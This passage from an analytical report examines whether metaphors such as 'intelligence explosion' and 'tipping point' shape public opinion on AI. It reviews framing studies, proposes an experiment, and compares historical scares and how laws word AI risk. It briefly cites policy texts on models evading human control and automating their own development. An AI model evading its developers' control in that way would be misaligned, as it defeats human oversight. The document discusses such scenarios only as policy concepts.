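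The FrameWorks Institute concludes from this that the metaphors improve understanding of bias. But the comparison group read nothing, and reading any explanation of AI bias should improve people's understanding of it, whichever verb the explanation uses. The larger effect of the version about power also suggests that the added information caused much of the improvement. Testing a passage that said AI "repeats" society's biases would have helped to separate the metaphor's effect from the explanation's, but the institute didn't do this. It also charted results for the two metaphors on different questions, so the charts can't show whether "amplify" worked better than "echo".

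In earlier interviews, the institute had tried other metaphors, including steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and a saw cutting a groove. All of them concerned bias or prediction, not the speed of AI progress. The amplifier metaphor comes from engineering, as do several metaphors for AI risk, but an amplifier has a volume control, unlike an explosion.

### What people compare AI to when nobody suggests a metaphor

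People who already think of AI as an explosion might react to the word differently from people who never have. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on which metaphors Americans already use. Its survey asked about 1,000 people a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like..." with the metaphor they thought best described how AI works.

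After removing unusable answers and some that looked AI-generated, the researchers were left with about 11,800 metaphors. A language model grouped them by meaning, and the researchers combined the groups by hand into 20 types. These are some of the most common types, along with those closest to a physical or runaway process.

| Type of metaphor | Share | What people had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife |
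| Brain | 10% | Human-level thinking, sometimes without emotions |
| Search engine | 9% | A version of Google that picks the answer |
| Assistant | 8% | Someone helpful who makes mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | Machines that resemble people, including the Terminator |
| Genie | 4% | A wish-granter, wizard or fortune teller |
| Lifeform | 2% | A plant or ecosystem that grows, perhaps beyond control |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | The ocean, a jungle, outer space |
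| Thief | 0.5% | Something that steals work and jobs |

None of the 20 types is an explosion, a singularity, an event horizon or a takeoff. The two closest are "lifeform" and "unexplored realm", which together make up about 4 percent of the answers and are mostly gentle. The lifeforms include a flowering plant and a tree of knowledge. People who compared AI to an unexplored realm tended to write about discovery and wonder, whereas Vinge used the inside of a black hole to describe a future that nobody could predict.

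Physical runaway images were therefore rare, but some, such as explosions, may be among the about 1,160 metaphors, a tenth of the total, that didn't fit any type. Even "thief", with 57 answers, got its own type, so a large number of similar answers about explosions would probably have got one too. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by searching it for the words.

The question also steered people away from such images. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI *works*, which invites comparisons with calculators and librarians, whereas "explosion" and "takeoff" describe how AI might *develop*. Someone might compare ChatGPT to a Swiss Army knife and still expect an intelligence explosion.

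People's metaphors for AI partly predicted how much they trusted it and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor explained another 3 percentage points, and how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem explained 6 more. The equivalent figures for willingness to adopt AI were 10, 2 and 5. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. These are only correlations, so people's trust may have shaped their metaphors.

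The American public's metaphors also changed over time. The share that implied a human-like AI rose by 34 percent, and the metaphors' average warmth rose by 41 percent. While experts were arguing about "explosions" and "takeoffs", more people compared AI to a teacher or a friend, and fewer compared it to a computer.

### Asking people about the singularity by name

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, a psychological study by Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), did use one of the physics words, "singularity". The researchers asked 159 Americans how they felt about the technological singularity, defined as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. They had found almost no earlier psychological research on the subject.

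Respondents feared the singularity more than they felt positive about it, with averages of 3.4 for fear and 2.6 for positive feeling on five-point scales. They agreed more with statements about bad consequences, such as increased loneliness (3.7), than with statements about good ones, such as more jobs (3.0). People who felt good about the singularity tended to have a better opinion of AI in general (a correlation of 0.57), while those who feared it tended to have a worse one (−0.30). Men reported less fear than women, and political views made no clear difference.

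Coelho and colleagues interpret this as showing that feelings about the singularity influence attitudes to AI. The data fit the opposite explanation equally well, that people dislike the thought of a more powerful AI because they dislike today's AI. The role of fear is harder to interpret, because the statistical model gives it a positive overall effect on attitudes even though the simple correlation is negative. Such reversals can happen when a model includes two closely related measures, here fear and general feelings.

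The study also can't show whether the word "singularity" frightened anyone, because all the participants answered questions about the same concept. One of the statements used to measure fear described AI surpassing human intelligence and becoming "uncontrollable", which would worry most people under any name. The researchers could have tested the label's effect by asking half the participants about "the technological singularity" and the other half about "AI that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself".

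### The missing experiment

The table sorts the studies by what differed between the groups. The last column gives the smallest effect that each experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting. Where the researchers published only the total number of participants, this figure assumes the groups were equal in size.

| Study | What differed | Smallest detectable *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Topic | 0.11 |
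| Trippenbach and colleagues | Topic (everyone compared all themes) | No separate groups |
| Hopeful and worried articles, May 2024 | Tone | 0.12 |
| Obozintsev | Tone | 0.42 |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, article experiment | Tone, and human-like or machine-like wording | 0.19 |
| FrameWorks Institute, last round | Explanation and metaphor together | 0.26 |
| Coelho and colleagues | Nothing | No separate groups |
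| Cheng and colleagues | Nothing (people chose their own metaphors) | No separate groups |

None of these studies compares two names for the same development, or a metaphor with a literal version of the same passage. An experiment that did so would be simple to write. Everyone could read this short passage, with a different phrase in the gap:

> AI research is approaching ___. AI systems may soon do most of the research that goes into building better AI systems, and AI may then improve much faster.

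The phrases would be "a singularity", "an explosion", "an event horizon", "a takeoff" and, for the literal version, "a period of faster progress". The gap for the phrase comes at the start of the passage because the crime metaphors had no effect when they came at the end. The passage gives no dates, since a reader who is told that the process will take 18 months doesn't need to infer its speed from the metaphor. Real articles often give dates, so a follow-up could add one and see whether any effect disappears.

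Participants would then answer three main questions:

- **Speed:** How long will it take AI to go from matching people to far exceeding them?
- **Control:** Once this process has begun, how likely is it that governments could slow or stop it, from 0 to 100?
- **Policy:** Which should the government do first: limit the use of AI to do AI research, require companies to report on their progress, help workers and public services adapt, or nothing new?

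If people reason from the source of each metaphor, "explosion" should increase support for limits, and "takeoff" should increase support for reporting, because pilots need instruments. "Event horizon" should lower the ratings for control among people who know what one is. Many participants won't know, and "takeoff" has several meanings, so the researchers should ask participants at the end what the word meant to them.

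A sixth version could say "a dangerous period of faster progress". If it had the same effect as "explosion", the cause would probably be general alarm rather than the explosion metaphor. The researchers should also have other people match the policies to the metaphors, and publish that classification before collecting any answers, to avoid repeating the dispute over whether neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement.

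The main expense would be the number of participants. Suppose each group has *n* people and the unit of measurement is one standard deviation. Chance alone makes the difference between two group averages vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*). To count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So the experiment needs

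*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*²

With *d* = 0.1, close to the average in experiments on political metaphors, this comes to about 1,570 people per group (using 2.802 before rounding). The five versions would require 7,850 people, and the sixth would bring the total to 9,420. Halving the effect quadruples the number required. Detecting an effect of 0.04, the average for metaphorical words, would take about 9,800 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.27, the average for metaphorical words on *beliefs*, would take only about 216. A modest experiment could therefore test whether "explosion" makes AI progress seem faster, but testing whether it changes policy preferences would take a large one.

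Some study designs would need larger groups. Comparing four metaphors with the literal version requires four tests, which raises the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this increases each group to about 2,230 people. Asking people to choose between two policies gives less information than asking for a rating, so detecting a rise in support from 50 to 54 percent, equivalent to a *d* of 0.1, takes about 2,450 people per group. If the researchers wanted to question people again a month later and expected 30 percent to drop out, they would need to start with more than 2,200 per group, even without the correction for multiple tests.

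Careless answers are another problem. Silva Luna and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but dropped the rule when they found it would remove about three-quarters of their participants. A short questionnaire would help. Any rule about reading time should apply to every group, which is easy when all the groups read passages of nearly the same length.

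The experiment would be informative even if the metaphors made no difference. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error on *d* is about ±0.07, so a result of zero would rule out all but very small effects of reading the word once. Recruiting the total of 7,850 people is also feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 in five months.

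## What happened when earlier technologies and dangers were described this way?

No experiment has tested what a striking image does over many years, so the best evidence comes from older dangers. Writers have compared nuclear power to a genie, population growth to a bomb, tiny machines to a spreading goo, and the climate to an object about to tip over. People met these comparisons repeatedly, which a laboratory can't reproduce. But accidents, elections and fuel prices were changing people's minds at the same time, which makes the effect of the comparisons hard to isolate.

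| Danger | Image | Who spread it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A runaway technology | Cartoonists, journalists and campaigners, mainly in the 1970s | People have already lost control |
| Population growth | A bomb or explosion | Hugh Moore (1954), Paul Ehrlich (1968) | There is no time for slow remedies |
| Nanotechnology | Grey goo | Eric Drexler (1986) | A single accident could be fatal |
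| Climate change | A tipping point | Hans Joachim Schellnhuber (2004), James Hansen (2005) | Stay short of the threshold |

### Nuclear power and the genie

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani followed the American debate over nuclear power from 1945 until after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They studied television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted what they found into "packages", each a central idea with the arguments, slogans and pictures that usually go with it. In the "progress" package, nuclear power is the next step in economic development. In the "runaway" package, people have released something they can no longer control, like a genie or Frankenstein's monster. In other packages, nuclear power is a bad investment, a devil's bargain, or an unaccountable industry.

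Describing nuclear power as a runaway technology gives the least help with policy. If companies are hiding risks, a government can inspect them, and if reactors lose money, it can stop paying for them. But if the technology is already beyond control, a government can do little about it.

For twenty years the progress package had little competition. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how talk of the "peaceful atom" had an almost sedative effect on Americans who feared atomic weapons. When some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the accident got very little attention. Gamson and Modigliani contrast this with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. By then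 journalists had several critical packages to choose from. They also had *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, which had opened twelve days earlier.

According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, coverage of the Three Mile Island accident mostly used the runaway package and the one about unaccountable companies. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The contrast with 1966 suggests that the available images affect how journalists treat an accident, but the two accidents also differed. At Three Mile Island, officials contradicted one another for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave.

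Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30 percent were opposed. Immediately afterwards, they were roughly evenly divided. The Los Angeles Times (1994) pointed out that the accident killed nobody, and that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than they would have by staying. It also cited the sociologist Allan Mazur's finding that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. If he is right, the choice of image may have mattered less than the number of stories. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, which also draws on Mazur, adds that reporters were generally accurate and that most of their errors came from government and company sources. Gamson and Modigliani thought journalists and the public each draw on the other, and didn't claim that media packages cause opinions.

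In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the historian J. Samuel Walker calls the Three Mile Island accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. A presidential commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and regulators then demanded better training for operators, clearer control rooms and workable emergency plans. These measures came from finding out what the operators had seen on their instruments and why they had misunderstood it, which nobody could have learned from the image of a genie.

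American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. These dates don't fit very well with the common view that fear ended reactor building in the United States, or with the view of the journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, that scare stories had almost paralysed the industry. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, and borrowing had become expensive. William Lanouette, writing in the *Wilson Quarterly* in the 1980s, listed plants abandoned in four states within a year. Even the successes were slow and expensive. Diablo Canyon in California had taken 17 years and $5.6 billion, and Shoreham in New York 12 years and $4.2 billion.

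Public fear did matter at the Shoreham nuclear plant. The plant never went into commercial operation because the county and the state refused to take part in the evacuation plan that regulators had required since Three Mile Island. Fear could end a project that was already in trouble, although it probably didn't cause the industry's general decline.

### The population bomb

Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from paper cups, published a pamphlet called *The Population Bomb* in 1954. *Time* ran a cover story on the "population explosion" in January 1960, some months before von Foerster's doomsday formula appeared. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, borrowed Moore's title for his 1968 bestseller.

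Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* presented population growth as a bomb on a timer that had to be defused before it went off. Schools for girls, better health care and rising incomes all reduce birth rates, but they take decades, so the metaphor made them look useless. Ehrlich made a similar case by comparing population growth to a cancer, writing that doctors had been treating the symptoms when they should have been cutting out the tumour. His book opened with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

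Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* sold millions of copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought four or more children ideal fell from about 40 percent in 1967 to 23 percent in 1971. Ehrlich may have contributed to this drop, but American birth rates had been falling since the late 1950s, the contraceptive pill had been on sale since 1960, and more women were taking jobs.

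Ehrlich's influence on governments is also easy to exaggerate. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Lyndon Johnson was already using food aid to press India for changes in farming and birth control in the mid-1960s. Ehrlich provided a justification for going further. An Indian minister had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, and Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgeons. He acknowledged that this might be coercion, but called it "coercion in a good cause".

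India did go further after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975. Her government argued in its 1976 population policy that the country could not wait for education and economic development to bring birth rates down. Officials had sterilisation quotas to meet, and some withheld pay, licences or ration cards from people who refused. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later counted nearly 1,800 deaths connected with the sterilisations. Gandhi lost the next election. The number of sterilisations then fell below a million, because many Indians had come to distrust even the voluntary part of the programme.

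The 1976 policy follows the same reasoning as the bomb metaphor, but that doesn't prove the metaphor caused the policy. Officials who already wanted quick results would have found another way to argue that time was short. The suspension of civil liberties probably mattered more than any phrase, because it removed the courts and newspapers as possible checks on those officials.

The evidence from China is better. Song Jian, a specialist in guiding missiles, applied the mathematics of control engineering to population in the late 1970s. He calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, the country would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces how these projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. This comes close to supporting the claim about governments, since she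 shows officials reasoning from a borrowed model. But they borrowed equations with a definite output, not only a vivid word. The equations also held the birth rate constant for a century, although it had just fallen by about half in ten years without a one-child rule.

The famines of the 1970s killed millions of people, but not hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and the growth rate of the world's population peaked at about the time Ehrlich's book came out. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive over the next decade. Their prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. People who dislike environmental warnings have retold the story ever since, usually in arguments unrelated to metals.

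### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, building things from molecule-sized parts, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined an "assembler" that could build almost anything atom by atom, including a copy of itself. If copying takes 1,000 seconds, the number of assemblers doubles 36 times in ten hours, and one becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. Drexler wrote that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

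Drexler's self-replicating machines would multiply exponentially, so their growth has no mathematical singularity. How far they could spread depends on whether they stay confined to a bottle of raw materials. "Grey goo" was the name for machines that had escaped and could feed on the living world. Drexler concluded that people could not let certain kinds of accident happen even once, which would rule out the usual way engineers make a technology safe, by learning from failures.

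Few people took much notice of grey goo for more than a decade. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up some research, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a murderous swarm of tiny machines. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on making nanomaterials. That April, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the expression. In June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

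The academies reported in July 2004 that they had seen no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, tiny grains of ordinary substances that companies were already putting into sunscreens and other products. A substance can behave differently in the body when its particles are that small. The academies therefore recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories limit workers' exposure, and that ingredient lists mention them. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to print "nano" beside such ingredients.

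The alarm about goo may have helped bring about this sensible result, though the ETC Group had been complaining about particles as well as replicators. The academies were useful because they examined what companies were really making, instead of spending a year on the machines in the newspapers, which didn't exist.

Drexler softened his warning about self-copying machines that same summer. He and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of molecular manufacturing, published a paper arguing that a factory could build things from molecules without free-roaming machines that copied themselves. They still thought someone might deliberately build a dangerous replicator, but considered an arms race more pressing. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

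"Grey goo", Eric Drexler's term for runaway self-replicating machines, became a liability for him. In a published debate in 2003, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Smalley's main objection was chemical, since he thought mechanical arms could not place atoms one at a time in the way Drexler needed. The strength of that objection did not depend on grey goo. But chemists and materials scientists seeking public money had an obvious reason to keep their distance from a man whom newspapers associated with the end of the world.

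The American public was not especially frightened of nanotechnology. In a survey reported in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, about 25 percent of respondents said they had never heard of it, even after the interviewer explained what it was, and only 16 percent felt at least somewhat informed. Among those who had heard of it, 59 percent supported it, compared with 28 percent of the rest.

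*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) tested different descriptions of nanotechnology in an experiment within a national survey. According to NISE Net, an American network for public education about nanotechnology, the survey reached 1,536 adults by telephone in 2004, at about the height of the alarm. The descriptions had consistent but not especially large effects on people's opinions. Statements about particular risks and benefits moved people more than general statements about the merits of science. This suggests that a mood of runaway technology may not affect opinion more than a plain account of what might go wrong.

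Learning about nanotechnology didn't reassure everyone either. Because those who knew about it tended to like it, some researchers expected support to grow as more people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in an experiment. In a research brief, Kahan (2009) reports that some 80 percent of about 1,800 Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, also by Kahan and colleagues, traces these opinions largely to feeling. When people then read the same balanced information, their reactions depended on their values. Those who favoured free enterprise and respected authority became more positive, while those who cared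 more about equality and community became more worried.

A later survey by Cobb found a different division. NC State reports that hearing about the risks as well as the benefits raised support among people who already knew of nanotechnology and lowered it slightly among those who didn't. Both results make it hard to predict how an alarming phrase will affect "the public", because the same words can shift opinion in two groups in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

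### Tipping points

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a German climate scientist, tried calling abrupt changes in the climate "switch-and-choke points" and "large scale discontinuities", but the phrase a BBC reporter picked up from him in 2004 was "tipping points". *Tipping Points and Climate Change* (van der Hel, Hellsten and Steen, 2018) traces how the phrase was then used in 326 newspaper articles and 301 scientific papers from 2005 to 2014.

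Sociologists began using the phrase "tipping point" in the 1950s for the departure of white families from neighbourhoods that Black families were moving into. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) applied it to fashions and ideas that suddenly spread. According to Making Science Public's *Tipping point* (2022), the first academic article to combine the phrase with climate change was by a sociologist writing about the car industry.

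A tipping point is the point past which a tilted chair falls without a further push and won't right itself. Applied to the climate, the term implies change that is abrupt, feeds on itself and is difficult to reverse. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, used it in this sense in a December 2005 lecture, saying that the Earth was near a tipping point but had not passed it. He also placed humanity on a "precipice". These images made the warning clearer and more frightening, but they still left people something to do, which was to avoid going past the point.

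Journalists at first put the phrase "tipping point" in quotation marks and credited it to scientists. Newspaper use peaked at 61 articles in 2007 and fell to 33 in 2009, while the number of scientific papers using the phrase rose from 7 to 30 a year. Scientists had begun to treat it as a concept they could define and investigate, asking how large a disturbance would push an ice sheet or a forest into a different state and which feedbacks would keep it there. Van der Hel and colleagues found that newspapers later used the phrase for almost any important change, often without suggesting that anything was physically tipping.

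Some scientists now think the technical term has failed too. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that people apply "tipping point" to ocean currents, electric cars, migration and food waste. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but takes too long to count as abrupt on a human timescale. Most climate scientists no longer consider the loss of Arctic summer sea ice a tipping point, though it was the first one they proposed. Estimates of the threshold for the current that carries warm water north through the Atlantic range from 1.4 to 8 °C of warming. In some climate models there may be no threshold, because identical emissions sometimes shut the current down and sometimes don't.

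A German online experiment in 2020 tested warnings about climate tipping points. Each of the 381 participants read a forecast of steady warming, a forecast that warming would become abrupt past certain thresholds, a short text that mentioned neither, or nothing. People who read about thresholds rated abrupt changes in the climate as more likely than those who read about steady warming did, at 5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale. But they were no more worried about climate change, and didn't consider it more catastrophic or less controllable. Both groups who read a forecast gave about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to environmental organisations than people who read nothing, and it made no difference which forecast they had read.

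With about 95 people in each group, this experiment was likely to detect an effect only if its size (*d*) was about 0.4 or more. Its participants were also already very worried about the climate. *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) used a larger and more varied sample of 851 Norwegians. Half read a two- or three-minute text on tipping points, and half read one of similar length on climate change in general. The text on tipping points raised concern slightly more (effect size 0.14, plausible range 0 to 0.27). Before reading, only 13 percent of the participants could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point.

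Neither experiment isolates the effect of the metaphor. In both, the people who read about tipping points also read different facts, such as that the climate could change abruptly, and a plain description of those facts might have worked as well. Still, the results are sobering for scientists who adopted the phrase to create a sense of urgency, because readers can accept that a process may speed up abruptly without becoming more afraid of it. The same may be true of forecasts about AI.

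The phrase "tipping point" might discourage people. Bellamy (2023) found that Britons doubted humanity would deal effectively with climate change, and were significantly more doubtful about tipping points, but they still strongly supported every response he asked about. In the German experiment, reading about thresholds didn't reduce people's belief that action could work.

Kopp and colleagues say that worries about abrupt change arguably contributed to the 1.5 and 2 °C limits in the Paris Agreement, but they think governments relied mainly on other evidence, such as economic damage and the danger to vulnerable countries. The geographer Mike Hulme sees more influence on science itself, arguing in *Metaphors* that the phrase changed some of the aims and funding priorities of climate research. This is plausible because researchers built a literature around the term, though they had studied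 abrupt change under plainer names before 2005.

Tim Lenton, who helped establish the idea of tipping points in climate science, says in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* that in his experience it helps people understand the risks. The article also describes a danger that scientists will lose credibility if people mistake 1.5 °C for a tipping point. The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial level, and anyone who had expected sudden catastrophe at that point could see that it hadn't happened. The agreed limit is a political choice about the long-term average temperature, not a threshold for sudden change.

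Officials have trouble with the vocabulary as well. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, started work on a glossary after people in government said the terms confused them. *An Up-HILL Battle* (Macneill, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions with 29 Met Office staff. Asked for a picture to go with "tipping point", one chose a chair because of a daughter who swings on hers, and another chose money because of a television game show. Groups then tried to match scientific definitions with dictionary ones, and none got more than four out of six right. The word "irreversible" shows why this was difficult. In the dictionary it means that something can't be undone, while climate scientists use it when natural recovery would take much longer than the period they are studying. An official who assumes the dictionary meaning may give up on something that scientists only meant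 would recover slowly.

### When the images helped and when they did harm

In these cases, useful preparation came after people replaced the image with a mechanism. Investigators at Three Mile Island asked about valves and training, and the British academies asked which particles were in which products. Climate scientists similarly moved from the image of a tipping chair to particular ice sheets. In India, by contrast, officials went straight from the emergency to a number of sterilisations, without addressing why couples wanted large families. The equivalent for AI would be to move from "explosion" to questions such as who can start an automated research programme and how outsiders would know.

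With nanotechnology, the image of a far-fetched danger doesn't seem to have distracted people from ordinary harms. If anything, it led the government to look into one. Nuclear power is more worrying. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, who also warned of tipping points, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. Each plant that a country gave up out of fear of a rare accident probably led to more of these deaths. It is impossible to say how many to blame on the image of a runaway reaction, because utilities cancelled many plants for financial reasons.

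The people who lost credibility had made claims that outsiders could easily check or mock. Ehrlich predicted famines in a specific decade. Drexler gave no date, but his image was so memorable that it overshadowed everything else he had written, including the caveat about the bottle. Hansen and Schellnhuber have fared better so far, partly because they warned of a danger without naming the year it would arrive, and partly because the world has kept warming.

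### What the cases can't show about AI

All four images are famous, so this sample overstates how much attention metaphors usually get. It leaves out forgotten metaphors and dangers that never had a good image. Asbestos and leaded petrol did enormous damage without anyone comparing them to a bomb or a genie, and it would be useful to know whether a better phrase would have got them banned sooner. It is also impossible to observe how events in India and Pennsylvania would have gone if the dangers there had been described differently.

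The record of earlier warnings is weak evidence about whether the warnings about AI are correct. Ehrlich was wrong about famine because of facts about wheat yields and family size, which have no bearing on r, the number that determines whether automated AI research would speed up or slow down. For the same reason, the credibility of climate scientists, who had decades of temperature records, doesn't make warnings about AI more credible.

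It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was wrong or helped prevent the danger. If governments limited automated AI research and no intelligence explosion followed, some people would credit the limits and others would say that the danger had never existed. Ehrlich's defenders credit family planning and new crops with preventing the famines he predicted. Birth rates in many countries were falling before the programmes he favoured began, which makes that claim a little easier to judge, but there might be no such evidence if a government acts early on AI.

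AI also differs from the earlier technologies in that many people have direct experience of it. Hardly anyone had encountered a nanomachine when newspapers began covering grey goo, and few people have been inside a reactor. More than a billion people use AI, so they can compare an alarming phrase with their own experience. That might make them harder to frighten than the Americans in Kahan's experiment, or it might only reassure them about the wrong thing, because people can't learn from a pleasant conversation with a chatbot what happens when a company sets a million copies of it to work on its successor.

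## Which policy documents use these words, and how?

The AI law that the European Union adopted in 2024 lists models "training other models" among the dangers. This is the start of the loop that I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, but the law describes it without the metaphor. American and British officials have mostly done the same. The metaphor appears mainly in the titles of research papers and in headlines about them.

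The notable exception is a Chinese essay on the global governance of AI by Qing Yuan, published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. Qing warned that AI might threaten human survival during 智能爆发, which can mean an "intelligence explosion" or, more loosely, an "intelligence burst".

### Laws and government texts

A company can obey a law only if it can tell what the law covers, so a law's scope can't depend on a model's distance from a singularity, which nobody can measure. This section compares only the documents' definitions, lists of risks, titles and headings, except for the *Qiushi* essay. Definitions and lists have the most effect on what companies must do.

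European wording became more exact over time. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the rest, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. Its list of capabilities to consider includes self-improvement and automating AI research and development. An official European text therefore used the literal term, self-improvement, more than a year before "intelligence explosion" became news in Washington.

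American state laws describe a bad result more than the process that might lead to it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" partly in terms of a model evading the control of its developer or user. In New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, a "safety incident" could include a model doing something no user had asked for, if this showed an increased risk of serious harm. (The governor signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments.) A company could automate nearly all its research without meeting either description. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly states that the first laws requiring companies to disclose information about their most advanced AI did not focus on signs of automated research.

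In the United States, the Biden administration came closer to naming the process behind an intelligence explosion. Its October 2023 executive order referred to models that could evade human control, and an October 2024 memorandum told the government's AI testers to check whether models could automate the development of other models. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, which is also a metaphor, but one of competition rather than explosion.

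The British government's texts use even plainer language. The Bletchley Declaration, which Britain, 27 other countries and the EU signed in November 2023, mentions "unintended issues of control". A discussion paper the government published for the Bletchley summit has a section called "Loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries with Britain's AI Security Institute as secretariat, also has a section with that title.

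These texts do contain borrowed words. "Frontier" comes from the edge of settled land, and "foundation model" comes from building. But "frontier" has become a technical term in California's definition, as "singularity" has in mathematics. California defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, so the word's original meaning doesn't affect whether a model qualifies.

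### Trump's new name for AI

In the most recent White House text, the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". He signed it on 29 September 2026. The week before, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes his prediction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

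The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. It doesn't change existing laws. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for privacy professionals, points out that people who run AI compliance programmes now have to deal with a new official term alongside the old legal definitions. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

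"Super" is Latin for "above", so the new label describes a height rather than a physical process. Unlike "explosion" or "takeoff", it doesn't imply anything about how fast AI will improve, whether anyone will get a warning, or whether people could stop it. The order is still a deliberate attempt at framing, because Trump chose the word for its associations. His stated objection to "artificial" was how it sounds.

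The main problem is that this usage blurs a distinction. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but under the order, a federal agency would use almost the same word for software that sorts its mail. On 23 September, the day after Trump's remark about winning, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. A voter who understood the word as the president uses it could reasonably think they wanted to ban chatbots.

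CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the new term. By November, Trump seemed less sure of the technology. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from his remark that "it may be too super".

The table covers the laws and official texts, along with the *Qiushi* essay, which has no legal force but appeared in a journal of China's ruling party.

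| Date | Body and text | Passage | Metaphor there | Wording beside or instead of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | White House, Executive Order 14110 | Definition of the models covered | None | Evasion of human control |
| Nov 2023 | Britain and others, Bletchley Declaration | Paragraph on risks | None | "Unintended issues of control" |
| June 2024 | EU, AI Act | Recital 110 | None | "Training other models" |
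| Oct 2024 | White House, national security memorandum | Instructions for testing | None | Automating the development of other models |
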